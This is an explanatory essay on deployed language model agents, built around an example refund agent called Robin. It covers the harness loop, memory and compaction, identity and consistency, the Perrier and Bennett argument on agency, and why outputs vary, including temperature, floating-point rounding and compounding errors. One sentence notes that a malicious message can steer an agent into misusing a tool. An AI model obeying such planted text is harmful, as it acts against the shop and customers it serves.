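# Reliability, Identity and Consistency of Deployed Language Model Agents

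## What is a language model agent, and what does deploying one assume?

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, using the model's text to trigger actions and returning the results to it as new text. The model itself only produces text, continuing whatever it receives one small piece at a time, based on patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When software connects that output to an email account, a payment system or a web browser, it can send a message or move money. Chatbots answer questions and retrieve information, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's email, work out a reply and send it, an example given in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

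Companies and consumers now give tasks to language model agents, and public bodies are considering doing so. Anyone who gives an agent a task expects it to behave much the same each time and to remain the same agent from one day to the next, and expects an identifiable person or organisation to answer for what it does. Each expectation depends on particular parts of the system.

### One refund request, step by step

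Suppose an online shop deploys an agent for customer service. On 1 December a customer writes that the kettle she bought on 3 November has stopped working, and she asks for her £40 back. The example uses the mechanics that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A shop's agent would differ from Codex mainly in its instructions and tools.

The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and stores its memory. The harness places the message at the end of a much longer text. That text begins with the system prompt, the privileged instructions that come before any conversation. Here, the system prompt includes the agent's name, Robin, and the shop's rules that it refunds faulty goods within 60 days and that refunds above £100 go to a supervisor. The text also includes definitions of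 the tools, which are the operations the model may request. Each definition gives the tool's name, a description and the inputs it requires, which for the refund tool might be an order number and an amount. The harness also adds the date, the customer's account details and any notes from earlier contacts. All the text the model receives for one output is called its context.

Some of this text takes priority over the rest. In OpenAI's interface, every message has a role. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). OpenAI's server controls the system message, and the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the shop) supplies the instructions and tool definitions, so two organisations write the privileged part of Robin's context.

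Software then converts the context into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a fragment of text. The model generates more tokens, and the software converts them back into text. The result is either a request to run a tool or a message that ends the turn. The kettle case takes three calls to the model, and a fourth when the customer comes back.

| Call | Text that is new in the model's input | What the model outputs | What the harness does outside the model |
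|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool definitions, date and account details, the customer's message | A request to look up the order | Queries the order database and logs the result |
| 2 | The lookup request and its result: one kettle, £40, 3 November | A request to refund £40 on that order | Checks the sum against the £100 limit, then calls the payment system with the shop's key |
| 3 | The refund request and the payment system's confirmation | A message promising the money within two days | Delivers the message and ends the turn |
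| 4, on 4 December | The promise, and the customer's complaint that nothing has arrived | A request to check the payment | Queries the payment system |

The harness also resends all the earlier text with every call. Codex does this by design, so that each request is complete in itself and OpenAI doesn't have to store the conversation for customers who forbid it. If each of *n* calls adds about *k* tokens, the harness sends about *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, which grows with the square of the number of calls. OpenAI reduces the computation by reusing its earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the text. Editing earlier text would prevent some of that reuse, which is a reason to only append. When a user changes the agent's permissions partway through, Codex adds a new notice and leaves the old one in place, so the model receives both.

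The refund makes lasting changes to the payment record and the log, but not to the model. The refund in call 2 is also separate from the message in call 3. Robin's announcement of a refund is generated text, and only the payment record establishes that money moved. Bolin makes the same distinction in coding, where every turn ends with a message to the user but the agent's main product is often the code it edits.

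The fourth call works as shown because the customer returned to the same session, a continuous series of exchanges that share a history, so the harness could resend the promise word for word. If she had opened a new chat, the context would have held the system prompt, the tools, her complaint and whatever the harness fetched from memory, the text it keeps between sessions. If the harness had saved no note of the promise, the model would have received no information about it. This kind of memory is "just another form of context" (Perrier and Bennett, 2025, *Position*), and it leaves the model itself unchanged.

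Products differ in how they write these notes. OpenAI says ChatGPT's original saved memories were created only within a conversation, depended on strong cues such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip, and tended to become outdated. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that curates memories automatically from past chats. A newer OpenAI feature, described in MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, converts a person's activity on a Mac into text files that later sessions receive as context.

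The history can also grow too long for the model within a single session. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together, and an agent may request hundreds of tool calls in one turn. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote a plain summary. The current version includes an encrypted item that the harness passes along but cannot read. In a long enough dispute about the kettle, Robin's promise might reach the model only in this condensed form.

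Developers outside OpenAI also use this loop. In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 recorded conference talks by practitioners and found a repeating cycle of reasoning, action and observation among the foundational patterns, together with separate stores for working, long-term and shared memory. Because the speakers were describing their own systems, the talks are good enough evidence of how people commonly design agents, but much weaker evidence of how well those agents work.

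### Identity and consistency

A run is one attempt at the refund. An instance is a running copy of Robin with its own context, and on a busy Monday the shop may have fifty of them going at once. This makes it unclear what a customer means by "the same agent", partly because the word "identity" has three meanings.

Identity over time is whatever makes an agent at a later moment the same agent as before. The customer who returns on 4 December expects to deal with the Robin that promised her the money. By then, the shop may have rewritten the system prompt or switched to a newer model, and the instance that produced the promise may have stopped running. People disagree about which of those changes, if any, would make Robin a different agent.

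A persona is the name, role and character that the deployer or user gives an agent to present. "Robin" is a persona, and so is the friendly tone that the system prompt prescribes. Consumers now write personas too. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that appear as colourful characters. Owners can customise their Dots, and Voorhees named his Puck (Voorhees, 2026, *OpenAI's Dots*).

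Credential identity is a verifiable identifier that shows which agent is acting and for whom. Robin's credential is the key that the harness presents to the payment system. Personal agents often use their owner's credentials instead. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched the same month as Dots, uses stored passwords without access to their text and can pay with a single-use card number, according to Meta's launch release, *Introducing Muse* (WebWire). An owner's password identifies the owner but does not, on its own, identify the agent using it.

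These can change separately. The shop could rename Robin and keep the key, the memory and the model. It could also replace the key without any customer noticing. All fifty instances may share one persona and one key while each works from a different context. If a log then recorded only the key, someone reading it could tell that the shop's agent paid a refund, but not which instance paid it.

"Consistency" also has several meanings. Consistency across runs means that the agent does the same thing when the harness submits the identical context again. If the shop replayed the kettle request ten times, the agent would make the same refund decision each time. This can fail because the model samples its tokens from a probability distribution, so its answer can change even when the context doesn't. Consistency across rewordings means that the agent treats customers the same way when they describe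 the same fault differently. One customer might write that the kettle's dead and she wants her money back, another that the appliance has developed a defect within the statutory period. An agent could be perfectly consistent across runs and still treat the blunt customer worse than the formal one. Consistency over time means that the agent treats a case the same way in December and in March, or at the start and end of a long session. Drift is gradual movement away from the agent's initial behavior.

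An average success rate does not show how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each settle 90 per cent of requests correctly. One fails on every purchase made with a gift card, a tenth of the total, and on nothing else. The other fails at random on one run in ten, whatever the request. The second agent has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of handling the same request correctly ten times in a row. The shop can send gift-card cases to its staff, but it has no comparable way to isolate the random failures. Reliability is a broader term than success rate, and covers how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent works and how limited the harm is when it fails.

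### Who approves an action

The harm a failure causes depends partly on whether anyone could have stopped it. An agent's autonomy over an action is therefore best defined by who must approve that action before it takes effect.

At the lowest degree, only a person can take the action, and the agent can at most advise. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that OpenAI leaves tasks such as changing a password to the user. At the next degree, the agent prepares the action and a person approves it each time. In an OpenAI demonstration, a Dot finds two dinner options, pulls up the details of the chosen order and waits for approval before placing it. Muse also asks for permission before it sends an email or buys something.

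At the next degree, a standing rule replaces approval of each action. Under Robin's £100 limit, for example, the shop has approved every smaller refund in advance, and only larger ones go to a supervisor. Users of Dots can set custom rules that block specific actions or require approval for them. The approver can also be another piece of software. Meta runs a second agent, the Sentinel, on the same machine as Muse but separate from it at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel allows it. The Sentinel asks the user when it needs to. At the highest degree, the agent acts without prior approval. Dots do background research this way, but with read-only tools.

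Dots have an activity view where the owner can follow and redirect work in progress, and Muse keeps an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Both features help a person catch mistakes, but neither makes the agent wait for that person's approval before it acts.

Because the definition applies to actions, one agent usually operates at several degrees of autonomy at once, and the mix can change. Voorhees found that his Dot started with access only to its own virtual computer and asked for each additional tool when a task required it. Similarly, in the talks that Su and colleagues reviewed, company teams that worried about errors and user confidence started with simple tasks and increased autonomy in stages.

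### What deployment takes for granted

Perrier and Bennett observe that proposals to use agents in industrial, social and governmental settings depend on treating them as normal agents, with coherent goals that persist as circumstances change. Perrier and Bennett dispute that premise. Each setting also adds its own assumptions.

A business that deploys an agent assumes that its output is repeatable and its error rate is known. The business tests the agent on a sample of cases, decides that the failures are few or cheap enough, and plans its staffing around the result. This assumes that the agent will behave in production as it did in the test. OpenAI Presence, a product for customer service and internal company work introduced in July (OpenAI, 2026), follows this pattern. Each deployment starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems or supporting insurance claims, and the agent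 gets only the knowledge and access it needs for that job. The business decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over. Before launch, teams run the agent through common requests, edge cases and riskier scenarios, and automated graders check whether it reached the right outcome, followed policy and handed over to a person when it should have.

OpenAI runs its own English-language telephone support on Presence and reports that the agent resolves 75 per cent of incoming issues without human help. A manager deciding how many phone staff to keep would depend on a figure like this, but it measures how often no person had to step in, not how often the caller got the right answer. After launch, Codex examines production sessions and proposes changes to the agent, and staff test these against the current version before a controlled rollout. Over ten days, this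 process cut handovers to humans by 15 percentage points. OpenAI therefore also assumes that new tests will catch anything an update breaks. Other firms are at an earlier stage with Presence. The bank BBVA is exploring voice support in Mexico, and SoftBank is testing conversations in Japanese.

Consumers assume something closer to what they expect of a person. They expect the assistant to have the same manner and the same knowledge of their affairs from one day to the next, and to do what it said it would do. People who use an agent for company rely on this even more, since its familiar character is most of the reason they return. The makers of personal agents encourage this expectation. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presents them as "always-on agents", and a user can reach the same Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams without losing context. According to OpenAI's *Getting started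 with your dot*, the agent starts from ChatGPT's memory, learns how its owner likes to work and continues projects between conversations. It has been available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide since 2 December 2026.

Meta makes similar promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026), which describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". According to the full release, Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, such as considering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. It keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. A user who relies on this has stopped keeping track of the matter, and may have no reason to check if the agent loses the note about a friend's allergy.

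Personal agents will also request refunds for their owners. In one use listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. That request could well go to an agent like Robin, so the owner would depend on one agent to remember the purchase and on another to apply the shop's policy as it would for any other customer.

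Public bodies have stricter duties than shops, and a government deployment assumes that an agent can work within them. Suppose a tax office uses an agent to decide claims for overpaid tax. The office has to treat like cases alike, so two taxpayers with the same figures should get the same decision even if one writes poorly or they claim in different months. The agent therefore has to be consistent in every sense, and a low average error rate would not make up for inconsistency.

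The office also assumes that it can recover the reasons for a decision when a taxpayer appeals. To do this for a language model agent, it must at least keep the context that produced the decision, including the version of the system prompt in use at the time, the notes the harness fetched from memory and the results of each tool call. If the harness had already compacted the session, the record would also need the original material that was condensed. Even a full record contains only the model's inputs and outputs, and the office assumes that these will amount to a reason a tribunal can examine.

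Finally, an official is responsible for the outcome. The taxpayer's complaint goes to a named office with the power to reverse the decision and repay the money. For the official to be accountable in practice, the records have to link the payment to the credential that authorised it, the instance that used the credential, and the person who gave that instance its authority.

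## Do language model agents meet the conditions for being an agent?

In a February 2025 position paper, Perrier and Bennett argue that language model agents only poorly meet the basic conditions for being an agent. They attribute this to the language model inside each agent, which gives it neither clear boundaries at a given moment nor a stable identity over time. They don't oppose using such agents, but they want developers to measure how far a particular system is a single, lasting agent before, during and after deployment.

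### Four conditions and four traits

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, so Perrier and Bennett begin with the more basic conditions that would let an observer pick out an agent and recognise it again. They hold that a system must meet these conditions before anyone can credit it with planning or autonomy. Meeting them is not enough, since a stone could meet most of them.

| Condition | What it requires | What it would mean for Robin, the shop's refund agent |
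|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | At any moment, an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents | Someone can separate Robin from the model, the customer's message and the shop's other agents |
| Continuity | The agent stays the same from one moment to the next while it runs, though it can still adapt | The Robin that announces the refund is the Robin that requested it |
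| Persistence | The agent stays the same across separate sessions or instances, and small disturbances don't transform it | The Robin of 4 December is the Robin of 1 December, even in a new chat |
| Consistency | True descriptions of the agent don't contradict each other, and its actions fit its aims | Robin doesn't both apply and ignore the 60-day rule |

"Consistency" here means coherence. An agent that contradicted itself in the same way on every run would be consistent across runs but would still fail this condition. As a test of continuity and persistence, Perrier and Bennett propose that an observer should in theory be able to build a classifier that recognises the agent from its behaviour.

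Humans are stable agents because they have a body and a unified mind. Corporations get their stability from the stable institutions around them, above all the law. A classical software agent, such as a scheduling program, gets it from formal code and a narrow, fixed set of things it can deal with. Perrier and Bennett find no equivalent source of stability in language models, and attribute this to four traits they call pathologies.

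Language models are stateless, meaning they keep no record of one call for the next. Unlike a conventional program, a model does not move from one internal state to another as it produces output. Language models are also stochastic, so the same context can produce different outputs. Because they are semantically sensitive, a small change in wording can produce a large change in the reply, and an instruction can lose influence as the surrounding text grows.

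The fourth trait is linguistic intermediation, which means that the model deals with the world only through text. A false or ambiguous line about whether a payment succeeded would therefore affect everything that followed. Perrier and Bennett compare this with AIXI, a theoretical learning agent. Researchers at first thought AIXI was optimal in a precise sense, but later work showed that its performance depended on which idealised computer its designers chose for describing the world. Any guarantee about a language model agent's behaviour may likewise depend on the layer of language between the model and its surroundings.

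The same traits make the models useful. A model can serve any customer because it retains nothing, and its sensitivity to small changes in wording lets it follow instructions that differ only slightly.

### From a bare model to a planning agent

The main argument adds parts to a model one at a time and asks whether the identity problem goes away.

Suppose the shop sent the kettle complaint to a model without a system prompt, history or tools, and received one reply. The only evidence for an agent would be the message and the reply. An observer could not distinguish the supposed agent from the model, the customer's words or the shop those words describe. Sending the same message again might produce a different reply. Asking about the agent could also change the answer, because the question becomes part of the input. If two people each wrote to "the shop's assistant", an observer could not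 tell from the texts whether they had reached one agent or two.

A language model can hold a coherent conversation when earlier exchanges are added to its context, but that coherence then depends on whoever selects, shortens or arranges the text. The boundaries between agents also remain unclear, because instances that start from the same system prompt share much of their context.

External memory carries information across sessions and supports longer tasks, but the model can still produce a reply that contradicts a record it has just received. With external memory, two apparent agents may also run on the same model and read from partly overlapping stores, and Perrier and Bennett see no clear way to decide whether these are two agents or two views of one system. An agent that switches between stores may also lose continuity.

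Tools bring the clearest gain for anyone who has to reconstruct events later. Tool requests follow a fixed format, which makes them more predictable, and the harness can log them, which gives a partial audit trail. But the model still generates each request as text, so an instruction that led to a refund in one context may lead to a different action in another, and a malicious message can steer the agent into misusing a tool. Several agents may share the same tools, and if an agent writes programs for its own use, an observer may struggle to say which code is part of the agent.

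Planning modules prompt the model to set out steps before acting and to review them afterwards. Perrier and Bennett grant that these methods have brought impressive gains in reliability. But the plan is more text, and they argue that a single contradictory token can undo it. A conventional program would update a variable after each step, whereas the model writes a sentence in place of the variable, and that sentence may be wrong. The written reasoning also does not reliably match the process that produced the answer. Any claim about the agent's state of mind is therefore an inference from its outputs.

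Perrier and Bennett conclude that these additions reduce the symptoms without removing the cause, since each one still works through a model with the same four traits. They report no experiment. Anyone can confirm that the model is stateless by design, because a harness resends the whole history with every call, but whether agency requires the four conditions is a philosophical question that no test could settle.

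The claims that matter most to a deployer are empirical: how often an agent with memory contradicts its own records, how much its decisions change when a prompt is reworded, and how often one error ruins a plan. The paper shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. The studies it cites on sensitivity to wording date from 2021 to 2024, so they describe older models. Perrier and Bennett call the extent of the problem "largely an empirical question", and *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) provides ways to measure the conditions.

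### Two objections and a conjecture

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that other agents have these traits too. People and companies vary from day to day, yet no one doubts that they are agents. A model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, also retain information much as a memory does, and its replies are rarely chaotic. They reply that researchers can rarely locate a particular memory inside a model or draw a boundary around it, and that the retained information may be wrong. They add that people and companies satisfy the identity conditions in some other way, as a person does by persisting however anyone describes her.

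The point about locating memories is weak, because nobody can find the neurons that hold a shop clerk's promise either, and clerks also misremember. The point about description is stronger. A clerk stays the same if we call her by another name, but a few new sentences in Robin's system prompt could change which refunds it grants.

Another objection is that identity doesn't matter as long as the agent does its job. Perrier and Bennett accept that the problems may have limited consequences in some uses and that future models might hold state of their own. They maintain only that the consequences could be considerable in complex, high-stakes planning. By that reasoning, a shop with good test results could reasonably ignore the debate for £40 kettles. But some jobs extend over time. Keeping a promise takes at least two actions, the later one guided by the earlier, so a shop that tests whether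 Robin keeps promises is already testing a form of continuity or persistence.

They also conjecture that nobody can remove the instability without losing the breadth that makes language models valuable. A more rigid system varies less in its behaviour, so it is easier to identify and more consistent, but it can do less. They offer no proof of this, only an analogy with the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, where a simple model gives steady estimates but may miss real patterns, and a flexible model can capture those patterns but gives estimates that shift with each new sample.

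Even if the conjecture is true of a system's behaviour as a whole, a deployer usually needs only certain parts of that behaviour to stay fixed. Robin's harness enforces the £100 limit in ordinary code, while the model remains free to discuss kettles in any style or language. Human plans have a similar structure. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes someone who keeps an overall plan to earn a law degree while switching from criminal law to tort law. Fixing a rule still has a drawback, since a valid claim for £101 now has to wait for a supervisor, but the shop can choose which rules to fix.

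### Is the whole agent stateless?

The model is stateless, but it is only one part of the agent. Robin also includes a harness, a classical program with stored notes, settings and logs. A whole can have properties that its parts lack. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses the example of human beings, who consist of cells without minds, to argue that an AI system's mechanical make-up does not by itself rule out agency or free will.

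In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) treat the whole system as having states. They describe an agent at each step by the text in its context window, the contents of its memory, its policy settings and the documents it has retrieved. Calling the model, saving a note or running a tool moves the system from one state to the next. In their earlier paper, they found that the model lacked this kind of transition.

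In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and argue that such systems can have beliefs and desires. They compare the model to a cerebral cortex and point to the files that store an agent's observations, goals and plans as sentences. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed that goal to the model along with important memories, and the agent invited every other resident and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would connect these conversations without the goal. Because Smallville's designers controlled both the town and the memory system, the case is better evidence that an agent built on a stateless model can pursue a lasting goal than that commercial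 agents do so reliably.

Storage alone doesn't settle the matter. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) warns that systems can "stage continuity" by retrieving notes that do not actually constrain what they generate next. Perrier and Bennett's 2026 paper gives a precise version of the worry. Suppose that the 60-day rule is in Robin's context early in a long session, and that the harness later drops it while shortening the history. A subsequent lookup shows that the customer bought her toaster 75 days ago. The rule was present at one step and the purchase date at another, but no single step contained both, so the rule could not guide the decision. If ◇*p* means that *p* holds at some step within a given stretch, then

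◇(*p* ∧ *q*) implies ◇*p* ∧ ◇*q*, but ◇*p* ∧ ◇*q* does not imply ◇(*p* ∧ *q*).

Perrier and Bennett call the difference the temporal gap. An agent could correctly answer separate questions about its name, role and rules, and still act at a moment when the relevant rule is absent. This gap is easier to address than statelessness because engineers can inspect what reached the model at each decision. They can also put some constraints outside the model. The £100 check operates whatever the context contains, and in the 2026 paper a policy setting or a disabled tool can also implement a rule. Hidden parts of the harness can also do harm. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents could carry on an apparently appropriate conversation while identifying themselves as the underlying model or harness instead of their persona.

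A whole agent can therefore have state and still lose parts of it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates the persistence of a conversation, a task, memories, learned skills, the environment and the authority to act, and recommends reporting on each. If Robin's harness loses the note of a promised payment but the payment key still works, Robin can still move money but no longer has a record of why it should.

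### The corporation as a model

Corporations also continue after the staff and directors who remember their past have left, and an employee who handles a complaint in March may never have heard of the promise a colleague made in December. Yet List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that there really are corporate agents over and above the people who compose them.

List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that if the best explanation of something's behaviour requires a property, we have provisional reason to accept that the property is real. Social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, so he thinks we have provisional reason to accept that firms and states are agents. He treats such group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware". He defines an agent as something with states that represent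 how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. He includes no separate condition about remaining the same over time.

The corporation shows that an agent can have a lasting identity even if its central part forgets. Perrier and Bennett already accept that legal practices can give a corporation its persistence, so the example does not refute their whole position. They object that language model agents have nothing comparable. That describes how people currently build and deploy the agents, and a deployer could change some of it.

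A company has minutes, accounts and contracts that bind whoever takes over, and rules about who may change them. The shop could likewise keep a ledger of Robin's promises, make the harness check it before every refund decision, and require a named manager to approve each new system prompt. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a related design, in which continuity depends on stored identity, memory and code, a traceable succession of versions, and authority over changes.

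The imitation is limited, since corporate records work largely because people read them and face consequences for ignoring them. A clerk could lose her job for denying a written promise, but a model faces no consequences for contradicting the ledger. List notes that people make up a group agent but typically only design and deploy an AI system. A company therefore already contains people who can notice when an action conflicts with a record, whereas the deployer of a software agent has to supply that check through code or staff.

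### Agency without a lasting identity

Perrier and Bennett say that language model agents struggle to meet any set of criteria for agency. Older accounts give a more mixed result.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) collects definitions from the early years of software agents. An influential one, by Wooldridge and Jennings, requires autonomy, communication with other agents or people, timely responses to the environment, and initiative in pursuing goals. Robin looks up an order without a person directing it, writes to the customer and responds to what the database returns. Initiative is easier to see in a personal agent that spots a price cut and proposes a refund claim. The hardest requirement for Robin to meet is having some control over its internal state, because its harness determines much of what is kept. The definition does not explicitly require that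 an agent remain the same one over time.

Franklin and Graesser's own definition of an autonomous agent is a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma". A bare language model fails for much the same reasons. Putting the model in a loop solves the first problem, since the results of its actions, such as the refund confirmation, come back as new text. It only partly solves the second, because Robin is active during a session but nothing has to run between the customer's visits on 1 and 4 December. The définition is not demanding, since Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat meets it.

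The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that agency depends on successful prediction. An observer treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) counts any system that people can predict reliably and extensively in this way as a true believer. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is doesn't help anyone predict anything new.

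This account tolerates a fair amount of randomness. Dennett points out that nobody can foresee every move in a chess game, but assuming a sensible opponent narrows a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Robin's phrasing can vary without harm if its refund decisions follow a pattern. Contradiction is more damaging, because Dennett accepts that when a person appears to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes. Similarly, if Robin gave refunds to customers who wrote formally and refused them to customers who reported the same fault bluntly, an observer would have trouble saying what rule it follows.

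Dennett's account therefore supports the consistency condition more than the persistence condition. Perrier and Bennett cite his earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) when they introduce persistence, but it also concerns systems that people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. A prediction requires a pattern that lasts for the period it covers, which may be a single session.

Bratman distinguishes acting from acting as a person does over a lifetime. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he writes that human beings are purposive agents but "more than that". People also reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as persisting through long projects. In a 2017 paper, he discusses Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If the man decides to stay and later changes his mind, each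 choice may still express a value he holds. Bratman concludes that the man governs himself at each moment but less fully over time. An agent that promises a refund in one session and disregards the promise in the next has still acted both times, but there is a comparable gap between its actions.

Identifiability and some degree of consistency are therefore plausibly conditions of agency, because without them nobody could say what was acting or what it was trying to do. Persistence across sessions matters for promises, long projects and accountability, but the party that persists need not be the agent. The customer who is owed £40 can get her money if the shop has a record of the promise and accepts that it must keep it, whether or not Robin is the same agent as before.

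A lasting identity also does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. List recounts the 1987 sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Everyone knew which company had run the ferry, but the law did not treat the company itself as responsible.

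## Why does the same agent act differently on the same task?

If the shop submitted the same kettle complaint to Robin twice, Robin could give a refund the first time and offer a replacement kettle the second. One cause is randomness in how language models choose words, which is how Perrier and Bennett would explain the difference. The hardware, the wording of the complaint and the tools can each change the outcome too.

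### Sampling and temperature

For each position in its output, a language model calculates a score for every token it could produce next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

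Suppose Robin has looked up the kettle order and the next token determines which tool it will request. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 3 | 100% | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| replace | 2 | 0% | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| escalate | 1 | 0% | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

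At temperature 1, two runs would produce the same token about 51 per cent of the time (0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090²). At 0.5, they would agree about 77 per cent of the time. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. A deployer who wants to keep the random draws can sometimes make them repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random sequence. Either setting should in principle make repeated runs identical, but the runs often still differ.

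### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. A model's scores come from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits.

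The order of the additions varies mainly because the load on the server changes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found in a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025). Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software divides long sums into blocks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, and this changes the order of the additions. Robin's reply about the kettle can therefore depend on how many unrelated requests reach the server at the same moment. Thinking Machines Lab rejected the common explanation that the order varies because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. It found that the calculation usually contains no additions that depend on which processor finishes first.

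These rounding differences are tiny, so under greedy decoding they change the output only when the top two scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), greedy decoding picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

The number format strongly affects how much results vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of greedy decoding in 12 settings with different types and numbers of graphics processors and different batch sizes. With 32-bit numbers, accuracy hardly varied between settings. It varied moderately with the 16-bit format FP16 and substantially with BF16, which is also 16-bit but keeps fewer significant digits. Models that write out their reasoning before answering varied more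 than models that don't, probably in part because longer outputs contain more near ties. If one token in 10,000 flipped, a 300-token reply would have about a 3 per cent chance of containing a flip, and a 50,000-token agent run would have about a 99 per cent chance.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by replacing the affected routines, including the one for matrix multiplication, with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the fix and identical outputs after it. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead at about 34 per cent. Whoever runs the servers has to install the fix, so a company that rents its model from a provider can't do it alone.

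### How a small difference changes what the agent does

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one. If Robin's output contains "replace" where another run had "refund", the harness contacts the warehouse instead of the payment system. The warehouse's confirmation then enters the context for every later call. The two runs now differ in what has happened outside the model as well as in their text.

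Many differences are harmless. Robin might look up the customer's account first or the order first, and grant the same refund either way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates consistency of outcomes from consistency of the path an agent takes. It adds that a varying path still makes compliance harder to audit.

An agent rarely receives the same input twice outside a laboratory. "The kettle's dead" and "I'd like to report a defect" contain different tokens, which lead to different scores. If the scores for "refund" and "replace" were already close, the customer's phrasing could determine which one the agent chooses, even on a server with no randomness. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" correctly but fails on "end my plan".

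The order of the material matters because the model's calculation depends on each token's position. Robin's memory search might return the note about a promised refund before several notes about deliveries on Monday, and after them on Tuesday. The model would have the same facts both times, but its scores could differ.

Tools and websites also change, sometimes without the deployer knowing. Rabanser and colleagues test how agents handle reordered data fields, new date formats and renamed tool parameters, and faults such as timeouts. Suppose the shop's order database began returning the kettle's purchase date as 03/11. If Robin read this as 11 March instead of 3 November, it would refuse the refund in the mistaken belief that the 60 days had passed. A personal agent on the open web is more exposed to such changes, since any shop can redesign its price-match page at any time.

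Changing the harness can also affect an agent's results. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of evaluation software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the older software, while the other three models showed no significant difference. On a newer set of tasks, GPT-4o and o3 each scored about the same with either software. The effect was therefore modest, at least for those older models and two setups from the same evaluator.

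### Errors over a long task

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and all *n* steps must be right, it completes the whole task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

An improvement in an agent's success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would be hard to notice in a single step, but it raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, errors are independent and the agent never corrects an error.

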